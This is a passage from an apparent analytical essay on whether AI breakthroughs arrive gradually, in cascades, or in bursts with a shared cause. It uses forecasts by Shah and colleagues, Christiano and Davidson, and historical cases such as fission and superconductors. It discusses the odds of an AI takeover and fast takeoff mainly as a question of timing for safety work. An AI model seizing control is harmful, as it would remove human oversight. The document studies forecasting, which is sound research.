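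Shah and colleagues expect a sudden gain in one narrow ability to do little harm, because real tasks also need other abilities, which would remain bottlenecks. This argument is reasonable for a complicated plan carried out over months. It is weaker for finding a flaw in widely used software, where an AI may need only one ability and people can supply the rest.

### Smooth curves and sudden surprises

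There is fairly good evidence that general ability rises smoothly. Shah and colleagues cite research that predicted models' average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on two broad sets of tests were harder to predict, and researchers who extrapolated to ten times as much computing power were off by up to 20 points.

Performance on individual tasks is much less regular. On some tasks, models make no progress as they grow and then improve sharply, which researchers call *emergence*. Part of the effect comes from the scoring, which can make a steady gain in skill look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 60% of the time passes less than 1% of the tests. At 80% it passes 11%, and at 95% it passes 60%.

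Shah and colleagues do not think this settles the matter. People usually care about the whole answer, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after the surprise, when they know which skill to look for, so it gives no time to prepare.

In the literature on emergence, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Two examples were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because it misled language models. Both steps involved about ten times as much computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A developer who tests models throughout that period may see gradual improvement, while an official who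 looks at AI only every 20 months sees a sudden jump.

Continuous testing can fail too. Developers may overlook an ability until people start using the model, and Shah and colleagues count on users to find what the company missed. They also say that the change would be abrupt for everybody if outsiders discovered a way to get much better work from models already on sale. Millions of users would then gain new abilities at once, before anyone had tested them for safety.

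DeepMind's plan therefore allows for some surprises, if they are not too large, too general or too frequent. A model should not go from useless to reliable in one step, and a sudden gain should stay within a narrow area. Surprises should also be rare enough for developers to handle each one with reasonable resources, since a company can't keep making emergency efforts. The condition on frequency assumes that there will be enough time between surprises, which the bottleneck argument does little to support. Five narrow surprises in one month could overwhelm the people who have to respond, even if a broad measure of ability stayed almost on trend.

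### Gradual progress can still be dangerous

DeepMind's continuity assumption is that AI ability grows smoothly with research inputs, which allows progress to be fast in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research done each month could rise enormously, and abilities with it. Shah and colleagues would still call this continuous, because ability would rise in step with the research. They agree with Yudkowsky that cycles and self-improvement could cause drastic acceleration, but disagree with him about whether a small increase in research could produce a huge increase in ability.

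*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how such acceleration might unfold. Early systems speed up research only slightly, so the first stages take a little less time than people would expect, but later systems do most of the research, and the last stages take much less time. Shah and colleagues cite a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the median time from AI that can automate 20% of human mental work to AI that can automate nearly all of it is three years.

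Other forces could slow this down. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Rising investment has also driven some of the recent progress, and investment is harder to keep raising once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither effect alone guarantees a slow takeoff.

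Someone who expects gradual progress can still see a high near-term risk, as Christiano's statements show. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff that people could make safe. Yet he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). That month he also told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and he put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

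These figures are hard to reconcile with his forecast about world output. The world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years, so superintelligence in 2027 would probably arrive before such a doubling had even begun. Astral Codex Ten reported that he gave such a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even while he was the leading advocate of the gradual view.

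He now worries mainly about whether anyone could use the warning that gradual progress gives. He told Patel that slowing down would be painful for the laboratories, partly because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing their models or methods. He also doubted that they assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

### Even gaps in research, shrinking gaps in time

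If progress is gradual, the gaps between breakthroughs should follow the amount of research and computing power that goes into them. An example that Christiano gave in 2021 makes this concrete. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of AI research. It might take another six months to double it again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling brings one breakthrough, these are the gaps:

| Speed of research | Time to the next breakthrough | Research done, in months at the original speed |
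|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 |
| 4 times | 3 months | 12 |
| 8 times | 1.5 months | 12 |
| 16 times | 3 weeks | 12 |

Every gap contains the same amount of research, and no breakthrough makes the next one easier than it would be on a smooth trend. Yet if the pattern continued, the whole series would fit into a year. If each safety measure took three months, the one for the first breakthrough would be ready well before the second, and the one for the second would be ready just as the third arrived. After that, safety work would fall behind unless AI sped it up as much as the rest of research, which is what DeepMind hopes for. AI can't speed up every part of a response that much, since some parts depend on laws, factories or people installing updates.

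Researchers can distinguish gradual progress from a cascade by counting breakthroughs per unit of research or computing power. Breakthroughs may cluster in time in both cases, but if progress is gradual, the clusters should mostly disappear when counted this way. In a cascade they should remain, because one breakthrough makes others easy and they follow soon after. Gradual progress should also produce a series of weaker but useful versions before every major breakthrough.

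The test works only if researchers choose the measure of inputs beforehand. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who looks for a step that seems continuous can find one in any process, and AI research has many steps. A large leap on a broad measure, without a matching rise in the chosen inputs, would count strongly against the gradual view.

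## The view that clusters have a shared cause and run out

Breakthroughs can also cluster because they share a cause. In AI, that cause could be more computing power, more money, a new dataset or a better method. Once people have solved most of the problems it put within reach, the next cluster won't begin until there is another new cause.

In chemistry, for example, Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff developed a spectroscope in 1859 that could identify an element by the colours of light it gives off when heated. According to the University of Waterloo, chemists used it to discover caesium, rubidium, thallium and indium. Finding thallium did not depend on having found caesium. The discoveries came close together because one instrument could detect all four elements.

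Even here the causes were somewhat mixed. Distillations' *The Thin Green Line* describes how the chemist William Crookes changed where he searched after hearing that rubidium had turned up in the residue of distilled mineral water. He found thallium in May 1861, in a sample left over from his student days. The spectroscope made the discovery possible, but the news about rubidium may have sped it up.

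### Why the gaps are short at first

Suppose a new method makes twenty problems solvable, and each takes ten months to solve on average, whatever happens to the others. The average wait for the next solution is then ten months divided by the number of problems still unsolved. (This assumes that a problem is equally likely to be solved at any moment.)

| Problems still unsolved | Average time since the method arrived | Average wait for the next breakthrough |
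|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 7 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 13 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 26 months | 10 months |

Half the breakthroughs arrive in the first seven months, and the rest take about 29 more. The first gaps are only about two weeks long, even though the branching number is zero, meaning no breakthrough sets off another. Real problems differ in difficulty, and people solve the easy ones first, so the early gaps are even shorter and the late ones longer.

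### Independent discovery

If several people make the same discovery without knowing of one another, none of them can have caused the others' success. Something available to all of them probably made the discovery possible.

The discovery of sunspots is a well-documented case. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, the Englishman Thomas Harriot drew them on 8 December 1610. Johannes Fabricius and Galileo saw them in the spring of 1611, and the German Jesuit Christoph Scheiner in the autumn. Scheiner did not know about Harriot or Fabricius, and he quickly wrote three letters for publication to claim that he was first. All four had telescopes, which astronomers had been using for only about two years. If Harriot had never looked at the Sun, the other three would presumably still have found the spots.

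A near-tie is stronger evidence of a shared cause when the discovery used to be hard. Suppose two groups work on a problem that takes a group twenty years on average. Once one group has solved it, the chance that the other solves it independently within a year is 5%. If a new tool cuts the average to one year, the chance is 63%. But even without the tool, if twenty other groups are working on the problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it within the year is also 63%.

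In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are focused on the problem. AI research often meets both conditions, which may explain why two laboratories proved the same theorem on the same day in 2026.

How often this happens is less clear. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 independent discoveries, but Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such a list shows only that they happen. Structural biologists record almost all their protein models in one database, and about 2.9% of the proteins there involve independent discovery by more than one team. For US patents, the figure is about 0.02%. Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common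 for ideas that people know will be big. People know this about solutions to famous open problems, so a near-tie on one may partly reflect how many people were trying to solve it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for common origins in citation data. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced earlier work and grouped those that had displaced the same work. In Merton's mathematical model, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, but they found a long tail, in which a few earlier works had very many successors. The long tail could arise because some discoveries are much riper than others or because the discoverers influenced one another. For example, they count the double-helix papers of Watson and Crick and of Franklin and Gosling as independent, although Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray work.

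Their method may also miss many real cases. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show that the citation measure the method relies on can drop from its highest value to its lowest when one of two papers reporting the same breakthrough cites the other.

It is also easy to name a shared cause after the event. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn explained why several scientists arrived at the conservation of energy between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s by pointing to three common influences, including an interest in engines (Bowler and Morus, 2020). *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands his list of pioneers from 12 to 20 and finds a noticeably different set of influences. A shared cause is more convincing when it has a date, as the telescope does, and when people can say in advance which problems it should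 affect.

### How a burst ends

The history of the telescope also shows the pause after a burst. Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in January 1610, but nobody found a moon of another planet until 1655, when Christiaan Huygens discovered Saturn's moon Titan. Astronomy's *March 25, 1655* (2026) describes how he and his brother had improved their telescopes by grinding better lenses. Giovanni Cassini then found four more of Saturn's moons between 1671 and 1684.

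Better instruments were only part of the reason the pause ended. Observers in England and Danzig had already seen Titan but mistook it for a fixed star. Some problems stay unsolved because nobody looks carefully enough, even with adequate tools.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that bursts in AI run out. The researchers analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is born in the first year in which at least ten papers use it, if at least ten also use it the following year. It dies after failing this test for three years in a row, but can revive later.

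The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and declined after each rise. AI gained more from the second wave than the first, while in the rest of computer science the share fell below its pre-2012 level.

Lu and colleagues also fitted the number of living ideas to an S-shaped curve, which ecologists use for a population that levels off at the most its environment can support. Each breakthrough raised this ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. With large language models, the number began to fall before it reached the new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs are exhausted faster.

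Their explanation is that a successful method attracts too many researchers. New methods often combine older ideas, so when nearly everyone works on the current winner, fewer people develop the alternatives that a successor would need. Of the 918,862 moves they recorded by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. They also measured how papers spread their attention over keywords, on an index from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (extremely concentrated). The index was flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale over the same period, perhaps because editors could no longer match papers to experts.

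On this view, each breakthrough makes the next new method harder to find, which is the opposite of what happens in a cascade. This is a stronger claim than that the easy problems run out, and it implies that the longest pauses should follow the biggest bursts.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in structural biology. New ideas increased as cryo-electron microscopy, which can image proteins in near-atomic detail, became a standard method. The number of new ideas was already falling when a leading journal named the technique method of the year in late 2015. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, brought a second, smaller rise from late 2018. It also revived ideas that had nearly died out, so a new method may reopen a problem that an earlier one had exhausted.

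A simpler explanation may be that bursts fade because too few people try to overturn the current method, even when there is plenty of material for the next breakthrough. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Innovation by Displacement* that most research extends the dominant ideas and very little tries to replace them. They found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, although science grew enormously. They also found that new methods displaced earlier work more often than new theories did, which fits the idea that a method is often the shared cause.

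### Weaknesses of the noun counts

Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas. "Attention" was a common word long before it named the Transformer's central mechanism, so counting new nouns may miss that idea, while the name of a new chatbot can count as one. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns, but phrases can be product names too.

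The fixed threshold of ten papers is a bigger problem. A noun that appears in one paper in 50,000 will appear in four papers when the field publishes 200,000 a year, and in ten when it publishes 500,000. So growth in publishing adds new "ideas" to the count by itself, and slower growth adds fewer. A rush of papers after a famous result could produce part of the rise and fall even if researchers had new ideas at a constant rate.

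The data are least reliable for the most recent years. An idea counts as new in 2024 only if at least ten papers also use it in 2025, and the data come from December 2025, before databases had recorded all of that year's papers. Missing papers would make new ideas look rarer and make ideas still in use look abandoned. Ideas in the era of language models also seem to decline in these years, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

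The claim that bigger breakthroughs run out faster therefore rests mainly on AlexNet and the Transformer. The later of two declines would be steeper half the time by chance. The Transformer was also the bigger breakthrough as well as the later one, so its steeper decline could be due to anything else that changed over those years, such as the size of the field. The two breakthroughs also cannot explain all of the movement into AI, because the field gained more researchers than it lost in every year of the data, including the years before AlexNet.

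Noun counts also miss many of the breakthroughs that matter for safety. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds no new noun, because mathematicians have used the name for over a century. The data also end before the results of 2026. METR's time horizon for AI agents kept rising smoothly through the years when ideas were supposedly running out. There is fairly good evidence that bursts of new vocabulary fade, but it doesn't show that progress in AI capabilities fades with them.

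### If AI systems search for the next method

Someone who expects cascades can accept that every method runs out and still doubt that long pauses will follow. The length of a pause depends on how long it takes to find the next method. Human researchers took five years after AlexNet to find the Transformer.

In the example with twenty problems, a burst lasts about three years on average. If a new method arrives every five years, the pause before the next burst lasts about two years. If AI systems found an equally fruitful method every six months, breakthroughs would eventually come about every nine days on average. Each method would still run out, but the next burst would begin long before that, so there would be no pause.

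An AI system can write code and run experiments that lead to a better AI system, whereas a telescope could not help Huygens grind a better lens. The bursts would then form a cascade, in which the breakthroughs within each burst share a cause that came out of an earlier burst.

AI systems may, however, search as narrowly as people do, or more so. Thousands of copies of one model, trained on the same literature, could easily favour the same dominant method, and Lu and colleagues cite research which found that AI tools narrow the focus of science. A company could tell its agents to try unfashionable approaches, but testing each one properly may take a lot of computing power. The cascade view's reply is a good reason not to forecast long pauses from the past record alone, but it doesn't show that AI systems will find new methods quickly.

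### Bursts and pauses

If breakthroughs share a cause, the gaps should grow longer as the burst goes on, and the problems that remain should be harder. A long pause should then follow until something new arrives. This would give safety researchers time to catch up, but politicians may lose interest in the meantime.

The bursts of records in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* fit this prediction, but they could also be fading cascades. A pause in published results is also ambiguous, because companies may be keeping new results private. The clearest evidence against this view would be a burst in which the gaps between breakthroughs kept shrinking without a new model, method or supply of computing power.

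## Whether inventions have clustered in the history of technology

The three views first disagree about whether breakthroughs cluster. Economists argued about the same question long before anyone asked it about AI, because some of them thought that clusters of inventions drove the growth of whole economies. They listed *basic innovations*, meaning new products or processes important enough to create an industry, and dated each one by its introduction.

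### Schumpeter's swarms and Mensch's clusters

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose *Business Cycles* (1939) started the dispute, thought that innovation caused booms. A radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitators, who improve it and add related innovations, and the economy grows until their competition erodes the profits. Later writers credited him with a stronger claim, that major innovations arrive in clusters about fifty years apart. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, argues that Schumpeter never said this and almost certainly didn't believe it. In Schumpeter's theory, a single innovation could start a boom if it was radical enough. He also wrote that "there is nothing in the working of our model to point to periodicity", if periodicity means a constant interval.

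In a cascade, one innovation makes others possible or profitable, and a swarm of them follows. If unrelated innovations bunch together, the explanation must be chance or a shared cause, such as a war or a depression. Most economists who tested "Schumpeter's hypothesis" looked for bunches of unrelated innovations, so their results are little evidence about cascades within one technology.

Schumpeter was partly responsible for the confusion. His theory was so flexible that it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against it, yet in practice he sorted economic history into three regular cycles. Other economists thought his theory did require innovations to cluster. In 1940, Simon Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations cluster nor explained why they should (de Groot and Franses, *Cycles in basic innovations*, 2005).

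In 1975, Gerhard Mensch argued that depressions cause clusters of innovations. In good times, firms can make money from existing technology, so they neglect risky new ideas. When their profits fall in a depression, they develop the inventions they had been ignoring. Mensch supported this by showing that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. If he was right, the shared cause was firms' new willingness to use knowledge that had been available for years.

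Mensch's evidence was weak. Clark, Freeman and Soete criticised him in 1981 for relying on a list that its compilers had never meant as a representative sample and that covered inventions more than innovations. They found much less clustering, and most of it came early in the recovery rather than during the depression. They also thought that the date of an innovation mattered less than when it spread, which could be many years later.

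Alfred Kleinknecht defended Mensch with a larger dataset. He combined several lists and counted an innovation more than once if several of them included it. This gives more weight to innovations that many experts considered important, but it also makes clustering look stronger. If every innovation counts twice, the average number per year doubles but the variance quadruples. A random series would then have a variance twice its mean, which looks like overdispersion.

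Kleinknecht also compared periods that he had chosen partly from the supposed dates of the long waves. Silverberg objects that this can pick out periods that had many or few innovations by chance. If innovations arrived at random, averaging ten per decade, the busiest decade in a century would typically have about 15 and the quietest about 5. Anyone who drew the boundaries after seeing when the innovations occurred could easily find one period with three times as many as another.

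### What Poisson regression found

An ordinary test of averages assumes that the data follow a bell curve. That is a poor assumption for basic innovations, because there are often none or only one in a year. The natural standard is the Poisson process, but a constant rate won't do either, since innovation has sped up over the centuries. *Poisson regression* lets the expected number of innovations, μ, change over time. In the simplest version,

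ln μ = a + bt,

where t is the year, a sets the starting level and b is the growth rate. Researchers choose the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely, and then check whether the counts vary more around this curve than chance allows.

Tests for clustering can be seriously wrong if they ignore the trend in the rate of innovation. De Groot and Franses estimate that the expected number of basic innovations rose from about 0.3 a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. If innovations had arrived independently at those rising rates, the yearly count would have averaged 1.1 over the whole period, with a variance of about 1.6. A test that assumed a constant rate would find overdispersion even though no innovation had affected any other.

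Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, applied this method to a new series that combined two earlier lists. They counted each innovation once and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed. A curved trend fitted better than a simple exponential one, but even with that trend the counts varied too much for a Poisson process. A *negative binomial* model, which has variance μ + αμ², fitted better. Here α measures how much the underlying rate varies from year to year. If α is zero, the model becomes an ordinary Poisson process.

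They tested several definitions of clustering. The weakest requires only overdispersion, whatever the order of the busy and quiet years. A stronger definition requires persistence, meaning that a busy period makes the next one more likely to be busy. The definition closest to the long-wave theory requires clusters to recur at regular intervals. They found evidence only for overdispersion. *Breaking the Waves*, the working-paper version, concludes that economists who explained long waves by clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

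The lack of persistence is evidence against the idea that basic innovations regularly set off others in later years, but it doesn't rule out cascades. Annual counts can't show one innovation leading to another within the same year, and a list of basic innovations leaves out most of the improvements that follow each one. With no more than eight innovations in any year, a weak effect would also be hard to detect.

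Random clustering can also come from cascades. Silverberg describes a model he developed with Verspagen, in which technologies are points in a large space and a new one becomes usable only when a chain of discoveries connects it to existing technology. Finding one missing link can therefore make several other discoveries usable at once. The model produces clusters without a regular cycle, and the clustering is stronger among more radical innovations. This fits the data, since patents arrive fairly smoothly and radical innovations don't. But matching the pattern is only weak evidence that the model describes the real cause.

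### The cycles in innovation data

De Groot and Franses reached a more positive conclusion two years later using Silverberg and Verspagen's data. They added regular waves to the Poisson regression, trying every whole number of years from 1 to 66 as the wave's length, one at a time, and keeping the five that fitted best. The table shows each wave's p-value, which is the chance of getting at least as good a fit if no such wave existed. The last column multiplies the p-value by 66 as a rough correction for the number of lengths they tried.

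| Length of cycle | Repetitions from 1764 to 1976 | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43 | 0.008 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 16 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 24 years | 9 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 6 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 61 years | 3.5 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Two of the five cycles are not statistically significant even before the correction. After it, only the longest, the 61-year cycle, is still significant, although the correction is somewhat too strict because cycles of similar length produce similar waves. But that cycle repeats only three and a half times, and the model assumes a simple exponential trend, while Silverberg and Verspagen found that the real trend was curved. A slow bend in the trend can easily look like part of a long wave. The model also assumes no overdispersion apart from the waves, so its p-values are too small if there is any.

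The timing doesn't fit Mensch's theory well either. Innovation peaked near the low points of the economy from 1883 to 1970, as he would expect, but de Groot and Franses found that the low points of innovation and the economy coincided from 1750 to 1850. They note that their cycle lengths are close to the Fibonacci numbers (5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on) but ask for more evidence before anyone tries to explain this.

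Even if a 61-year cycle were real, it would hardly matter for safety work, because it would only make innovations somewhat more frequent for a few decades and less frequent for the next few. People would have plenty of time to notice the change, and the cycle wouldn't imply that one breakthrough will follow another within weeks.

### How often technologies jump

The lists of innovations record when something new appeared but not how much it improved on what came before. AI Impacts measured this for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the brightness of lamps, by working out how many years of progress at the earlier rate each advance equalled. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, caused by 63 separate events. Ten of these events caused a jump of more than a century that was *robust*, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump stand out.

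Nuclear weapons are the most extreme recent case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that conventional explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than those. Some other jumps were easier to foresee. In 1919 an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough.

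AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figures overstate how common jumps are. It found at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress in 32% of the trends, and it treats that share as an upper limit for technologies in general. Such jumps account for only about 14% of the progress in these trends.

A separate estimate drew on a Wikipedia list of technologies. Its author looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. He guessed that only a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8%. The sample is fairer because the list's editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, but the judgements are subjective and mostly rest on encyclopedia articles. Eight of the technologies also appeared in AI Impacts' survey, which found discontinuities in only three of them, so 24% is probably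 too high a rate for discontinuities.

Neither study tested whether jumps cluster, but AI Impacts' totals allow a simple check. If jumps were spread at random over the 38 trends, some trends would have none and others several, and the Poisson formula gives the expected number of trends with each count.

| Number of jumps in a trend | All jumps over ten years: found | Expected | Robust jumps over a century: found | Expected |
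|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 trends | 3.8 | 26 trends | 26.3 |
| One | 6 trends | 8.7 | 10 trends | 9.7 |
| Two or more | 14 trends | 25.6 | 2 trends | 2.0 |

The largest and clearest discontinuities are spread across the trends almost exactly as would be expected by chance. The full set of 88 is heavily concentrated in a few trends, but much of this may come from the choice of measure. Of the 88, 73 were in 16 trends about product features, such as the size of ships, where one ambitious builder can beat the record by a long way. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, and some overlap, so the close match to chance among the large discontinuities is partly luck.

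Their dates don't show much clustering either. Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, and the other is an Egyptian pyramid. Two pairs of events were within about a year of each other. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph cable both date from 1858, and a German long-range gun in 1918 was followed by the transatlantic flight of 1919. If nine dates were picked at random from that period, two or more pairs would be this close about one time in five.

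In 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable, which caused another large jump. Grace thought it unlikely that either jump had caused the other. Two other ships had laid the first cable. She suggested that it may have been an unusually good time for determined individuals to carry out huge projects, which would be a shared but rather vague cause.

### Whether one advance speeds up the next

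Cascades should be easier to find within a single technology. In 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Part of the connection may come from the way AI Impacts measures discontinuities, which doesn't distinguish a jump from faster progress when measurements are far apart. Suppose a technology starts to improve ten times as fast as before, without any jump, and the next measurement comes two years later. That measurement will show twenty years of progress at the old rate, which counts as an 18-year discontinuity.

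*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives examples that don't depend on a single measurement. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, a roughly billionfold increase.

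He suggests that the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements for others to find, and that people learn faster once they can use it. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took a day to send a very short message and failed after three weeks. If this is right, the first breakthrough causes the next ones. The easy improvements should also run out, though a billionfold improvement over 15 years shows that this can take a long time.

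Korzekwa's main counterexample is computer hardware, whose performance kept rising very steadily even as engineers replaced the underlying technology several times. This is especially relevant to AI, which depends on that hardware, and it suggests that new methods can keep a trend going without making it steeper. Korzekwa also took most of his examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible discontinuities. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

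Even when one breakthrough clearly leads to the next, the next can take years if people lack the money or confidence to pursue it. The second working telegraph cable came eight years after the first, mostly because nobody would pay for it. Doubts about penicillin's chemistry and its medical value largely caused a ten-year delay in its development. In both cases, people had already seen that the idea could work.

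### Small advances in electronic parts

Famous inventions are a biased sample, so it helps to look at little-known products. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million catalogue entries for electronic components from two distributors. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, it tracks the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counts an advance when the record for that level rose by more than about 26% between measurements.

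M'Hamdi and Jeong's best-known figure comes from 29 capabilities that they selected by hand. Across 73 three-year periods that each began with an advance, they found that the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale). Because they chose periods that begin with an advance, the first year's share is bound to look large, so the figure does not by itself show that progress comes in bursts.

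Suppose a component usually improves by about 5% a year and occasionally by 44%, with each year independent of the others. If a 44% improvement is followed by two ordinary years, 79% of the three-year gain comes in the first year, so independent jumps would be enough to produce the result.

The figure is more useful as evidence about what happens after an advance. If one large improvement usually made another easy, the second and third years would often contain large gains too, and the first year's share would be lower. In this sample, those later years usually didn't contain large gains. However, the measure only counts improvements on the best previous level, so an unusually good year raises the standard for the following years and makes follow-up advances harder to detect.

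M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested the timing of advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities. A new advance was somewhat more likely soon after the previous one, as would happen in a cascade. They then shuffled the dates to see how often chance would give the same result. The p-value was 0.048 when an advance could move anywhere in the record, but 0.72 when it had to stay within the same eight-year block. The apparent clustering could therefore easily come from slow changes in the rate of progress, with no advance affecting the next. However, the test covers only 109 complete gaps, so it could miss a modest effect.

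They also tried to predict advances. One model used only the history of each capability, and another added twenty market indicators, such as how many manufacturers were competing and how quickly typical products were improving. The second model did worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested. Two of its indicators recorded recent advances in related capabilities, which should have improved its predictions if advances spread from one capability to another.

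This is only mild evidence against cascades, because M'Hamdi and Jeong added all the indicators together, and nineteen unhelpful indicators could have hidden the effect of one useful one. The catalogues also contained no prices or sales, so the result doesn't show that market data in general are useless for forecasting.

### From fission to the bomb

Statistics on hundreds of inventions can't show whether one particular breakthrough led to another. Following a sequence of breakthroughs step by step is a better way to find out. One of the most important sequences began with the discovery of nuclear fission.

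| Step | Date | Gap | Whether an earlier step led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists in Berlin find that neutrons split uranium | December 1938 | – | – |
| Physicists in Paris and New York find that fission releases more neutrons | March 1939 | 3 months | Yes. They looked for neutrons because of the discovery of fission |
| Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that a bomb needs only a small amount of uranium-235 | March 1940 | 12 months | Yes. The calculation depends on fission and the extra neutrons |
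| Scientists at Berkeley show that plutonium-239 also undergoes fission | March 1941 | 12 months | Yes, but it came from research on uranium, not from the bomb calculation |
| A reactor in Chicago sustains a chain reaction | December 1942 | about 20 months | Yes. It used the extra neutrons found in 1939 |
| The United States tests a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | about 31 months | Yes. It used plutonium, which larger reactors produced |

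This was a cascade, since every later step depended on the discovery of fission. That discovery led to several lines of work at once rather than a single chain. The war was also a shared cause of the later steps, because it supplied most of the money and urgency. Without it, the last two gaps would almost certainly have been longer.

The gaps between discoveries grew from three months to two and a half years, although each discovery made the next one possible. The early steps required small experiments or calculations, while the last ones required factories. A cascade can therefore slow down because its later steps take more work, even if there is plenty left to discover.

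How sudden this sequence looks also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. AI Impacts measured explosive power, which none of the earlier steps raised before the enormous jump in 1945. Physicists who knew about those steps had more than six years of warning, though secrecy kept much of it from everyone else. Korzekwa regards the bomb as the clearest exception to his rule that first versions are nearly useless. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium and the urgency of the war pushed its designers to make the first device practical, so the public had no warning from a weaker early bomb.

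### The superconductor records of 1986 and 1987

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911, physicists found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.4 degrees a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero, but physicists then broke the record several times in two years.

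| Material | Date | Gap | Whether an earlier step led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen, at about 30 kelvin | January 1986 | – | – |
| A similar ceramic with yttrium, above 90 kelvin | January 1987 | 12 months | Yes. Its discoverers set out to improve the first material |
| A ceramic with bismuth, above 100 kelvin | December 1987 | 11 months | Yes. The earlier discoveries started a search for related materials |
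| A ceramic with thallium, at about 125 kelvin | Early 1988 | about 2 months | Yes, through the same search |

The first material was surprising mainly because the theory had seemed to rule it out. By AI Impacts' method, it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, while the yttrium ceramic that followed was 140 years ahead. As people who expect gradual progress would predict, a weaker version came first, but only a year before the very large jump.

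For most of that year, hardly anyone worked on the new material. Other laboratories confirmed the result only late in 1986, and the yttrium ceramic followed within about three months. Researchers in Houston had noticed that pressure raised the temperature at which the first material worked. They and colleagues in Alabama then replaced lanthanum with yttrium, whose smaller atoms squeeze the structure from within. The later discovery used the earlier one directly, which is much better evidence of a cascade than the dates alone.

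The bismuth and thallium superconductors fit the idea that one insight can make many problems solvable at once. Once chemists knew that this family of ceramics was worth searching, they could try other members of it without waiting for one another. No new instrument or sudden increase in funding is needed to explain why the search began in 1986. The burst then faded, and the next clear record temperature, about 133 kelvin, came only in 1993.

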